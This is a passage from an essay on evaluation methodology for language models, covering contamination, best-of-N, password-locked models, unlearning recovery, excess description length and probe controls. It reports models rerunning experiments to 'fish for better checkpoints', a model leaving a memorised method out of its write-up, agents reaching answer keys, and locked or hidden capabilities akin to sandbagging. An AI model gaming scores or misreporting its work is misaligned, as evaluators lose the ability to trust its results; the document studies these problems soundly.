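Part of the disagreement is about how rare a solution can be and still count as something the model already had. One round of best-of-8 makes an answer at most eight times as likely. Ten rounds, each starting from the result of the last, could in principle make it a billion times as likely. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would eventually contain a correct solution, so they limit themselves to a practical number of attempts. *An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training* takes the other side on philosophical grounds, arguing that blind variation followed by selection produces genuinely new knowledge.

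The evidence so far supports a middle position. In these experiments, mostly on small open models, reinforcement learning has mainly made existing solutions likelier, but it can bring some problems within practical reach for the first time. If the trained model then solves new problems without a checker, that ability is its own. It would be a mistake to credit the base model with the same ability because it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, when only someone with the answer key could find that attempt. (Fine-tuning on worked examples raises a similar question.)

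### Choosing the best setup on the test itself

A tester can also select lucky results without noticing. Suppose a model is guessing at 100 yes-or-no questions, and the tester tries 20 prompts on them. Each prompt's expected score is 50%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the highest of the 20 will be about 59% on average. If the tester reports only that score, the model will appear to know some of the answers.

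Choosing the scoring rule or the layer of the network to read has the same effect, and 20 prompts, 30 layers and three scoring rules give 1,800 possible combinations. A choice made once for the whole test distorts the result less than best-of-N does. Picking one of 20 prompts adds at most 4.3 bits to the entire result, while picking the best of 20 attempts can add that much on every question.

Some setups really are better. In OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored roughly three times as high on a set of puzzles when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense a conversation that had grown too long. A gain that large is unlikely to be luck, and a model's own reasoning contains no answer key. But if settings matter this much, a tester who tunes them for only one of the models being compared can easily reverse the result.

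### Answers found by searching

Models with web access can find the answers to a test, because people post benchmark questions and solutions online. Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured this on six medical tests in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026). They mainly tested Tongyi DeepResearch, a model that searches the web over many steps. On MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance questions, it scored 72% without search and 87% with it. For 507 of the 2,089 questions, its searches found the question and answer together, and it got about 95% of those right.

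Without those 507 questions, the score with search is still about 85%. So unless the leaked questions were unusually hard, most of the 15-point gain came from ordinary research or from leaks that the detector missed.

A model can often find leaked answers while searching and still gain little from them. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a test based on American medical licensing exams, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without.

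In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) retested five search agents on difficult web-research questions after blocking the leaks. The agents had tried to reach benchmark material in between 2.1% and 11.2% of runs. Blocking it lowered their overall scores by 0.1 to 5.1 points. On the affected questions, Agents-A1, which had the most leaks, fell from 92% to 47%. Apodex-mini fell only from 81% to 76%, so it could apparently have found or remembered most of those answers anyway, and marking every leaked question as wrong would have made its score too low.

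Leaks are not inevitable, either. *Agent2World* (2025) compared everything its search agent had retrieved with the reference solutions and found no shared run of ten words in the 50 cases for which it gives figures. This method would miss a solution in different words.

Whether a search supplies the answer depends on what is being claimed about the model. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) points out that on the live web, looking things up is part of the ability being tested. A model that finds a drug's side effects in a medical journal has shown that it can do research, but not that it already knew them. If it found them in the answer key, it has shown very little about its research ability or its knowledge.

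The opposite mistake is to credit web search for answers the model remembered. BrowseComp tests hard-to-find facts and is meant to require long searches. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that one model answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions within four attempts and without any tools. More than half of the models' search queries started from their own ideas rather than anything they had retrieved, so they were often using the web to confirm a guess.

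The researchers then wrote 335 questions that depended on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. No model could answer even 2% of them without tools. With search, models scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although the two tests took people about the same effort. Most of that difference probably came from the models' use of memory on BrowseComp.

### Finding, remembering and working out

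A model without internet access can't look up an answer, but it may still remember it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which this became a problem. Models had to invent a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which people had recently published and in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

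GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper, so they had to work out a method. Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods it knew. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models also selected on noise themselves, rerunning nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

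Before Owen and Bye finished their write-up, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, using a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It never mentioned the method in its own write-up, but it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memory, which is surely right. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that Astra was better at inventing methods.

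Memory was not enough, however. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. The researchers gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, as a successful search would have, and it still fell short of the original result. So the test measured at least two abilities, having the idea and making it work, and for the newer models it can only provide evidence about the second.

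The test covered one invention and a handful of models, so the percentages may not hold for other research problems. Comparing the models is still useful because the older ones serve as controls without knowledge of SDPO, though imperfect ones, since the newer models may also be better at engineering.

### Controls for attempts, choices and tools

A naive control needs the same number of attempts as the target and the same checker. If no suitable control model exists, the tester can mark the target's attempts at each problem against the answer to a different problem. If a model gives the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts on 80% of problems, but gives the swapped answer on 45%, then its pass@1,024 score is weak evidence of reasoning. The success rate from guessing is probably somewhat higher than the swapped answers show, because a model may know roughly how large the right answer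 should be.

The tester can choose a prompt or a layer fairly by randomly splitting the questions into two parts before seeing any results, then using one part to make the choice and the other to measure the score to report. The prompt that got 59% by luck will then score about 50% on the second part. If the tester changes the prompt again after seeing that score, the second part has influenced the choice too, so the tester needs new questions to measure the next score.

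Three runs show the effect of tools better than two. The target might score 30% with no tools, 55% with search but with known answer pages blocked, and 60% with open search. The 30% comes from memory, reasoning or guessing, and about five points depend on the blocked pages. The 25-point gain between the first two runs is a rougher guide to what honest searching adds, because search can also turn right answers into wrong ones. When *LiveBrowseComp* removed every document that supported the right answer, the models' average fell from 26% without search to 6% with it. The remaining documents had misled the models on questions they could answer unaided.

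Blocking works only for pages the tester knows about, so somebody has to check the search logs too. Automatic detectors can raise false alarms and miss real leaks. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a program that looked for suspicious phrases reported 348 possible leaks, but people read them all and found that none was real. Many contained the words "ground truth", which the models were using for examples they had made up. The detector that Wang and colleagues used to spot answers raised no false alarms on one test but missed about a sixth of the leaks that people found.

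Testers can also plant canaries, random strings hidden in places a model has no legitimate reason to look during the task. If a string appears in the model's output, the model has accessed the place where it was hidden, and *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends not trusting the model's score. The absence of a canary is weaker evidence that the model didn't look, since it can read an answer key without repeating the string.

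## Worked examples and fine-tuning: bringing out an ability or teaching it

Testers often give a model solved problems before testing it, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. These examples help clarify what the tester wants, but they also contain right answers. If the model then does better, it may already have had the ability or may have learned it from the examples.

### Examples in the prompt

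Suppose a prompt contains 16 film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by one without a label. A model can learn from the examples that the texts are film reviews, that it should answer with one of two words, and which word fits each review. Only the last could teach it to judge reviews.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested how much correct labels matter by keeping the example texts and replacing their labels with random ones. They used six language models, each with two scoring methods, on up to 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions. Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points compared with correct ones, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

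Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. With the more usual scoring method, replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points more than shuffling the real labels did. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Giving only the texts or only the labels worked about as well as giving no examples. The examples had mainly shown the models what kind of text to expect and what an answer should look like.

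Random labels can serve as a baseline. If a model scores 60% with no examples, 72% with randomly labelled examples and 75% with correctly labelled ones, then 12 of the 15 points gained don't depend on the labels being correct. Only the other three could have come from the answers in the examples.

But this baseline is less reliable than it looks. Even in 2022 the results varied, and on a set of sentences about finance, random labels lowered one model's score by nearly 14 points. The most capable model in the study was GPT-3, and labels influence stronger models more. When Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, swapped all the labels in their examples, one OpenAI model's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5%.

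That model could still judge the texts, since it could not have been wrong so consistently on questions with two possible answers without telling the two kinds of text apart. It made that judgement itself and took from the examples the rule about which word to use. The largest models also did almost as well when the labels were "foo" and "bar", although they could not have learned in training which word meant "positive".

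Random labels may lower a strong model's accuracy as well as withhold information, because the model tries to infer a rule that isn't there. The gap in accuracy between correct and random labels would then overstate how much the model learned from the correct ones. A tester can check this with another baseline prompt that describes the task, lists the possible labels and shows some unlabelled texts.

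Smaller models respond differently. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that they never learned the reversed rule, citing a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. But it counts a prediction as an override only if it matches both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible when there are two labels. A more useful result is that about half the predictions matched the reversed labels, as they would if the models had guessed at random. The examples seem to have confused these models without teaching them anything.

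The random labels also need to be varied. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gave six small models eight examples that all had the same label, then tested them on items that needed the other one. None scored above 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. One model scored 42% when seven of the eight examples had the misleading label, and 0% when all eight did. If a tester chooses between two labels at random for each of four examples, all four will get the same label one time in eight. Shuffling the correct labels among the examples avoids this if they were balanced to begin with.

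Examples in the prompt can also correct a habit. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested models on pictures that contradict what their training would lead them to expect. With 16 examples, the probability the models gave to the right answer rose sharply for these pictures but hardly changed for ordinary ones. The examples may have taught the models to read unusual pictures, or they may only have shown them that this test required looking at the picture before answering, which the models could already do.

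### Models with a locked ability

An elicitation method is easier to judge on a model that is known to have the ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They define a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't effectively provide the capability. For translating French words, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary.

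To lock an ability behind a password, researchers trained a model to answer well when the prompt contained the password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password. The model's score with the password measures how much ability there is to recover.

On tasks with long answers, such as programming, fine-tuning on one good worked example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU needed a few hundred examples, probably because each answer is short. Examples from one branch of mathematics also recovered performance in other branches, which would be surprising if the model had been learning the mathematics itself from them.

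Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, which was often wrong. The locked models ended up more accurate than Llama 7B, though less accurate than they were with the password. They can't have got the extra accuracy by copying Llama's answers, so it must have come from what they already knew.

In another check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on more of the weak answers they already imitated. The models had nothing new to learn from these answers, yet scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Training can apparently weaken a lock a little whatever the examples contain, so a small gain after fine-tuning doesn't show that the model learned anything from the examples.

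In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues tried more techniques on models like these. Only fine-tuning recovered the code-writing ability of a model they had locked by circuit-breaking, a training method that hides an ability more securely than an ordinary password lock. Steering, which changes a model's activations directly while it runs, failed even on the multiple-choice questions, where prompting was enough. Combining techniques seemed to help, and they recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

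Fine-tuning may recover a deliberately locked ability more easily than one that a model happens not to show. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to do these tasks well shortly before locking them, which may have made the good answers easier to recover. When they locked tiny models from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as many examples. Fine-tuning that works on locked models may therefore miss some abilities in ordinary ones.

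### Why locked models are not enough

A tester could unlock every one of these models with a complete programming course, but the course would also teach models that had never known how to program, so it couldn't show what a model already knew. Tests on locked models measure only how often a method finds an ability that is there. The tester also needs to try the method on models known to lack the ability, to see how often the method teaches it to them.

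Suppose a locked model and a model without the ability both start at 10%, and a tester fine-tunes them on the same examples:

| Training | Locked model afterwards | Model without the ability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 20 examples | 70% | 15% |
| 5,000 examples | 75% | 65% |

An ordinary model that reaches 70% after 20 examples very probably had the ability already, but if it needs 5,000, the result is almost no evidence of what it could do before. Testing only the locked model would have made the longer training look slightly better.

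The weak model that the locked one imitates could serve as the control, but it may learn more slowly in general. If so, the training would seem to teach less than it does. Invented facts again avoid this problem, because the same model can serve as its own control before anyone teaches it the facts.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

This problem comes up in research on unlearning, in which developers try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. A model that no longer answers questions about a subject may have lost the information or may only have stopped giving it. Fine-tuning it on the same questions can't show which happened, because the training would supply the answers again.

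Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, begin with a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights of the original model, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the answer only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing helps to predict another. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The true answer is 1948, but we can imagine a model trained in a world where it was 1949. If someone who examined the weights after unlearning could tell better than chance which world the model came from, some of the information is still in them.

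Nobody can rerun history, so their actual test is indirect:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that nobody could work out from one another.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Randomly divide the facts into two groups, T and V.
4. Fine-tune the model on the facts in T.
5. Test it on the facts in V.

The training data in T contains none of the answers in V, so if the model gets many of those right, it must have kept them in its weights. Training on T can bring them out because the same unlearning hid the answers in both sets, and a model that starts answering questions from T may also start answering questions from V.

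Deeb and Roger mostly used Llama 3 8B, with 628 four-option questions in T and 157 in V. They trained both the unlearned model and the original model on T, then divided the unlearned model's accuracy on V by the original model's. For facts that the model had learned in its original training, this recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods, so most of the information was still in the model. This held as long as the unlearning had left the model's other knowledge largely intact.

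The recovery rate doesn't account for guessing. If the original model scores 80% on questions with four options, a model that had forgotten everything would still score about 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 31%. A recovery rate of 88% means that the unlearned model scores about 70%, and correcting both scores for guessing lowers the rate to about 83%. The correction makes the unlearning methods look slightly better, but they still failed to remove most of the facts.

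One of Deeb and Roger's sets consisted of invented people with random years of birth, so no model could have known the answers in advance. As a control, they took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, trained it on T and tested it on V. Its best score was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing, so training on T supplied very little about V. Luck alone could explain much of the excess, because they tried six learning rates and kept the best result from six passes through the data.

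For the main experiment with these birthdays, Deeb and Roger taught the model all of them by fine-tuning, then applied the three unlearning methods. Two of the methods had recovery rates below 35%, not far above the 28% that guessing alone would produce if the original model scored 90%. They suspect that facts learned in fine-tuning are more superficial and easier to remove, and they advise other researchers to test unlearning on facts from a model's original training.

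The naive control exists only for the birthdays, but the 88% figure is for real facts, where the argument depends on how carefully the researchers chose the questions. Training on the dates of 628 historical events may make a model a little better at guessing the dates of others. But the original model received the same help, and it is hard to see how this help could bring a model that had forgotten everything almost back to the original's level.

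### Why the facts must be independent

One of their question sets came from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. It contained two questions about the purpose of the same program in the 2014 Jeep Cherokee. If one is in T and the other in V, the training teaches the model an answer from the test.

Suppose that 40 of the 157 questions in V have a duplicate like this in T, and that unlearning has removed every fact. After training on T, the model gets those 40 right and correctly guesses about 29 of the other 117, for a score of 44%. If the original model scores 70%, the recovery rate is 63%, and the tester wrongly concludes that most of the information survived.

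To avoid this, Deeb and Roger discarded every question that was even moderately similar to another, which left 785 out of 3,260. But they missed a flaw in an early version of the birthdays set, where a few names appeared more than once with different years. With that version, training on T seemed to recover the unlearned facts. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, the researchers replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for two of the methods. It isn't obvious how a second, different birthday could have helped, which is a good reason to run the naive control on the exact test questions rather than rely on reading them over.

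The design doesn't suit every kind of knowledge. Deeb and Roger point out that a skill such as programming is hard to divide into independent parts, because practice with some problems helps with the rest.

A low score on V doesn't prove that the information is gone, either. If a model hides each fact separately, training on T might free only the facts in T. To see whether this happens, Deeb and Roger trained the first half of a model's layers to store the birthdays and then the second half to hide some of them while still giving others. Accuracy on the hidden ones fell to 35%, and training on T brought it back to 83%. The method can therefore overcome fairly selective hiding, at least in this artificial case. (Probes can also miss knowledge that unlearning has only hidden.)

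### Training without the right answers

Leaving the answers out of the training data is another way to see how much they contribute. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* builds on the method that failed to discover the invented preference for poems about the sun. Like that method, it uses the model's own predictions as examples for the next round and makes those predictions consistent with one another. Repeated fine-tuning in this way recovered 91% to 99% of the improvement that training on correct labels produced.

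With about 2,000 examples, the correct labels added very little that the model couldn't provide for itself, but with about 30,000 they added more. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* suggests this is because larger training runs probably teach the model something new, which seems right. The same kind of training can therefore mostly bring out an existing ability when there are few examples and teach a new one when there are many.

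There is a broader debate about whether the training that turns a raw language model into a finished product mainly brings out what the model already knows. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues that it does. It notes that reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics problems can produce better results than supervised training on millions of examples, and infers that the ability was already there.

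The number of problems is a poor measure of what training supplied, though. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt each problem many times, and the checker provides information about every attempt. Some supervised examples, by contrast, supply almost nothing because they repeat what the model already knows. Interconnects also acknowledges that training can teach new skills and that it is hard to tell when a skill is entirely new. It considers it safer to assume that the model has seen the skill before, but this is not a finding.

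### How much a few weights can hold

Researchers can limit what training supplies by limiting how much of the model it can change. Large models have billions of parameters, the numbers that make up their weights. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters closed 95% of it.

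Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, roughly estimate how much information that is. They trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of new parameters added to a model whose own weights stay fixed, to memorise sequences of random symbols. Random symbols have no pattern to learn, so any improvement in predicting them must come from information the adapter stored in training. The adapters stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per parameter.

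At 3.4 bits each, 100 parameters could hold 340 bits, which is enough for about 43 characters of plain text or the answers to 170 four-option questions, but too little to teach programming. The rate may not apply exactly, since these adapters had at least 12,000 parameters and the other experiment trained scattered individual parameters. But even if training used all 32 bits of each parameter, 100 parameters would hold only 400 characters.

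The limit is much less informative for ordinary fine-tuning. One adapter that Tan and colleagues tested had 1.15 million parameters and stored about 2.3 million bits, roughly as much as the text of a short book. An adapter of that size could hold a great deal of new knowledge.

Some training methods fill more of this space than others. Tan and colleagues planted random two-digit secrets in the answers of some training examples. Supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce the given answers, stored 92% of the information in the secrets. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model learned only from rewards for its own attempts and rarely or never produced a secret by chance. When both methods reached the same accuracy on three-digit addition, supervised training had stored about three times as much information specific to its examples as reinforcement learning had.

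To check what a model learned from fine-tuning, a tester can plant random numbers in the training examples. If the fine-tuned model can reproduce them, it has probably picked up other details from the examples too.

### Excess description length

A limit on parameters shows how much training could have supplied. To estimate how much it did supply, Donoway and colleagues propose a measure they call excess description length. It uses the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right label. In bits,

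loss = −log₂(probability of the right label)

A model that gives the right label a probability of 25% has a loss of 2 bits. At 87% the loss is about 0.2 bits. If training uses n examples, the excess description length is

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓ₁ is the loss on the first label before the model has trained on it, ℓ₂ is the loss on the second label after the model has trained on the first, and so on. L is the average loss of the finished model on new examples.

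Donoway and colleagues explain this with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same training questions. Only Alice has the labels, and she sends them to Bob one at a time. They use a code based on the model's predictions, so a label takes fewer bits the more probability the model gives it. After each label, both train their copies on it. The sum of the losses is the number of bits Alice has to send. Subtracting n × L removes the bits the finished model would still need for the same number of new labels. The remainder is the information that the model absorbed from the training labels and can use on new examples.

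Suppose two models each train on 100 examples. Both begin with a loss of 2 bits and finish with 0.2. The first model catches on quickly, with a loss of 2 bits on five labels and 0.2 bits on the other 95:

EDL = (5 × 2 + 95 × 0.2) − 100 × 0.2 = 29 − 20 = 9 bits

The other model's loss falls in a straight line from 2 bits to 0.2, so it averages 1.1:

EDL = 100 × 1.1 − 100 × 0.2 = 110 − 20 = 90 bits

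A tester who measured each model only before and after training would find the same improvement in both. But the second model needed ten times as much information from the labels, which suggests that it had more to learn.

Experiments seem to bear this out. *Bits That Count* found that bringing out an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform equally well. In a particularly useful test, Donoway and colleagues taught a model a skill, such as multiplication, before training it on the task they were measuring. The information needed for that task then fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. Because they had taught the skill themselves, they knew which model had it.

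### What random labels and answer formats do to the measure

A measure of what a model learned should be zero when there was nothing to learn. Suppose the training examples have four possible labels, assigned at random. The best the model can do is give each label a probability of 25%, so its loss is 2 bits per label, both in training and on new examples. For 100 labels, the EDL is 200 − 200 = 0. A model that memorises the random labels may become overconfident and do worse on new examples, which makes the EDL negative. When Donoway and colleagues shuffled the labels in real training sets, they got values close to zero.

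This assumes that the model chooses only among the possible labels from the start. Suppose instead that it hasn't yet learned to answer with a single letter, and gives each of the four letters a probability of only 2.5%. Its loss is then 5.3 bits per label at first. If it learns the format after five examples, those five add about 17 bits to the EDL, even if the labels are random.

Format learning can therefore look like a new ability. If the required reply is "The answer is B", a model may spend its first few examples learning to write "The answer is". Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring the loss only on the answer itself, or otherwise adjusting for the format. A run with shuffled labels can check whether the correction worked. If that run still gives 17 bits, the tester should suspect that about 17 bits of the ordinary result are format as well.

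### The training method affects the result

Excess description length (EDL) depends on how the tester trains the model. One factor is the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the weights. If the rate is very low, even a model that already has the ability will improve slowly, and its EDL might be 90 bits when a better rate would have given 9. If the rate is too high, the model may make erratic predictions during training or finish with a worse loss.

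Donoway and colleagues consider this desirable, because some training methods extract information more efficiently. That is reasonable for comparing training methods, but the 90-bit figure depends on the training method as well as the model. To compare two models, a tester should train both on the same examples in the same way, and preferably try several settings and orders of examples.

A low EDL is also ambiguous, because a model that learns nothing has an EDL near zero, just like one that already knew everything. A low EDL is evidence of a latent ability only if the loss fell a long way.

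### How a few bits can select a large ability

If a model's weights already contain the ability to write programs, the examples only have to show which ability to use, and 9 bits can be enough for that. Nine bits can select one of 512 possibilities, however complicated each of them is. The password in a locked model works the same way. Eight random lower-case letters contain about 38 bits and no information about programming, but they can switch on a skill that would take a textbook to describe.

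Donoway and colleagues go further and argue that a single yes-or-no label can provide many bits about which rule is correct. This is true only of a very surprising label. Suppose a learner is considering 1,024 equally likely rules, only one of which predicts "yes" for a certain example. A "yes" label singles out that rule and provides 10 bits, but the chance of getting one is only 1 in 1,024. Otherwise the label is "no", which eliminates just one rule. On average, a yes-or-no label can't provide more than one bit, so choosing reliably among the 1,024 rules takes at least ten labels, which is still very few.

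Needing only a few bits doesn't prove that the model already had the ability, because some rules are easy to learn. A model couldn't know in advance about the invented preference for poems that mention the sun, but a handful of labelled pairs would probably teach it that preference, since any good model can already tell whether a poem mentions the sun.

A naive control, a model known to lack the ability, can help here too. Suppose the target model reaches a loss of 0.2 with an EDL of 12 bits, and the control reaches that loss with an EDL of 90 bits, using the same examples and settings. The target probably had most of the ability already. If the control's EDL is also only about 12 bits, the task is easy to learn, and the target's low EDL is no evidence that it had the ability before training.

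## Probes trained on labelled answers

Fine-tuning can teach the target model the answers. A probe leaves the model unchanged, but the probe itself trains on correct answers, so its success may reflect what the probe learned from them rather than what the model knew.

To build a probe for truth, a researcher runs a few thousand statements through the model, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Perth is the capital of Australia". At the end of each statement the researcher saves the activations of one layer, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers called h, and labels the statement true or false. The simplest kind of probe is linear. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

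p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant until the probabilities fit the labels. The researcher then tests the probe on new statements. Larger probes have one or more hidden layers of their own and can learn more complicated rules.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers between 2016 and 2019 used probes to catalogue what activations contain, from grammatical categories to sentence length. But a model computes its activations from the text, and they may preserve nearly everything in it. With enough labels, a large enough probe can then learn almost any property of the text, whether or not the model works it out.

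### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to name the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. There were 45 possible labels, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the same labels at random. "Cat" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. ELMo can't have learned these labels, because Hewitt and Liang had made them up, so the probe has to memorise them. They define selectivity as

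selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes have similar accuracy on the real task. But the one with 1,000 hidden units could memorise a random label for nearly every word, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence that ELMo identifies parts of speech. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced the probe's accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining a probe, did not reliably help.

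Selectivity measures how much a probe could have memorised, not how much it did. If the activations already separate nouns from verbs, the probe can label words correctly without memorising them one by one. A selectivity of 26 therefore doesn't mean that ELMo contributed 26 points of accuracy and the probe the other 71.

The same control works for facts. Suppose a probe trains on 2,000 statements about 200 cities, and the test statements mention the same cities. It may learn that statements containing "Canberra" are usually true. To test for this, the tester can give each city a random label and train the probe again. If it scores 90% on the random labels, it can easily memorise cities. The tester can prevent this by keeping every test city out of the training statements. The control score then has to fall to about 50%, because the probe has no label to memorise for a new city. If the score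 on the real labels stays high, memorised cities can't explain it, but the probe might still have learned a general rule from its labels, for instance that longer statements tend to be true.

### Activations that identify the word

A probe can learn random labels that aren't in the activations, because the activations encode the words that determine those labels. If ELMo's activations make it easy to tell that a word is "cat", any probe can learn to attach the random label for "cat" to it. A high control score may therefore reflect how easily the activations identify words as much as it reflects the power of the probe.

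Hewitt and Liang found signs of this when they compared two of ELMo's layers. The linear probe labelled parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy from the first layer and 96.6% from the second, but its selectivity was lower on the first layer, at 26.0 against 31.4. They suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that the probe used this.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested the assumption that the random-label control measures only the probe in *Probing via Prompting*. They ran the control on GPT-2 and on a copy whose weights they had reset to random values. If the assumption were correct, each probe should score the same on both. But the linear probe's score on random labels fell from 49% on GPT-2 to 36% on the copy, and a larger probe's score fell from 70% to 46%.

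They also tested their own method, which trains a prefix for the prompt instead of a separate classifier. It had the lowest selectivity, at 20 points against 24 and 41 for the two probes. But on the reset GPT-2, it identified only 13% of real parts of speech correctly, no better than always giving the most common label, while the probes identified 39% and 48%. So it had learned the least from the labels alone, although the control task suggested it had learned the most.

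An untrained network is the more direct control for deciding whether a result comes from the model's training. The text, the labels and the probe stay the same, and only the training is missing. The result depends on how much of the network is untrained. Hewitt and Liang also probed a version of ELMo in which they randomised only the layers that combine words in context and kept the vectors for single words. The probe reached 96.3% on parts of speech, less than a point below its score on ELMo itself. Most English words have one usual part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word can get many of the labels right.

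A fully random network has the opposite weakness as a control. A probe learns little from its activations, whereas the more orderly activations of a trained model may let the probe learn a rule from its labels that the model never uses. As with any naive control, the best comparison is a trained model that lacks only the knowledge in question.

### Shuffling labels within groups

A probe can also succeed by detecting a statement's topic. If 80% of a test's statements about capitals are true but only 30% of those about rivers are, a probe that detects only the topic will beat chance. To measure this effect, the tester shuffles the labels among the statements about capitals and, separately, among those about rivers. Each topic keeps its share of true labels, but the labels no longer match the individual statements, so a probe trained on them can learn only from the topic.

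Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used a control of this kind in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They had a model solve problems step by step and saved its activations at every word or part of a word. Then they copied each saved state into a second run, in which the model had to answer at once, and recorded whether it answered correctly. The probe had to predict which states would lead to a correct answer. Earlier states tend to do so more often than later ones, so a probe might do well just by detecting how far the solution had progressed.

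They scored the probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random successful state above a random unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUC over 25 tasks was 0.84, and it fell to 0.55 when they shuffled the labels among states at the same position. Position therefore explains little of the result. But this shuffle also mixes labels across questions, so the score would also fall for a probe that only distinguished easy questions from hard ones. Shuffling the labels within each question would test whether the probe does more than that.

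The labels supply much more in another part of the study. For each question, Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the states that had led to the right answer and subtracted half the average of those that had not. Just before the model answered, they turned its state to point in the direction of the result, and accuracy rose from 46% to 85%. They conclude that for most questions the model's activations have a direction that leads to the right answer.

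That is true, but finding the direction required the answer key. Each question had about 185 saved states, and the key was used to identify the successful ones, as a checker does in best-of-N selection. Using one direction for a whole task left accuracy at 46%, and a program that tried to predict each question's direction from the prompt did no better. Repeating the procedure with a wrong answer as the goal would be a useful test. If the model gave that answer nearly as often, the 85% would reflect how easily the procedure steers the model, not what the model knows.

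### Hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out*

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known claim that models know more than they express in their answers. Given a list of candidate answers to a question and a method for scoring them, the paper pairs each right answer with each wrong one. It defines the model's knowledge, K, as the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher.

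An external score uses only the probabilities the model gives to words, while an internal score can also use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

One of their questions is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. When each answer was scored by the probability that the model Gemma 2 9B would write it, the right answer scored higher in 3 of the 8 pairs, so K was 0.375. The count rose to 5 when the model was asked whether each answer was correct and the score was the probability it gave to "correct", and to all 8 with a linear probe.

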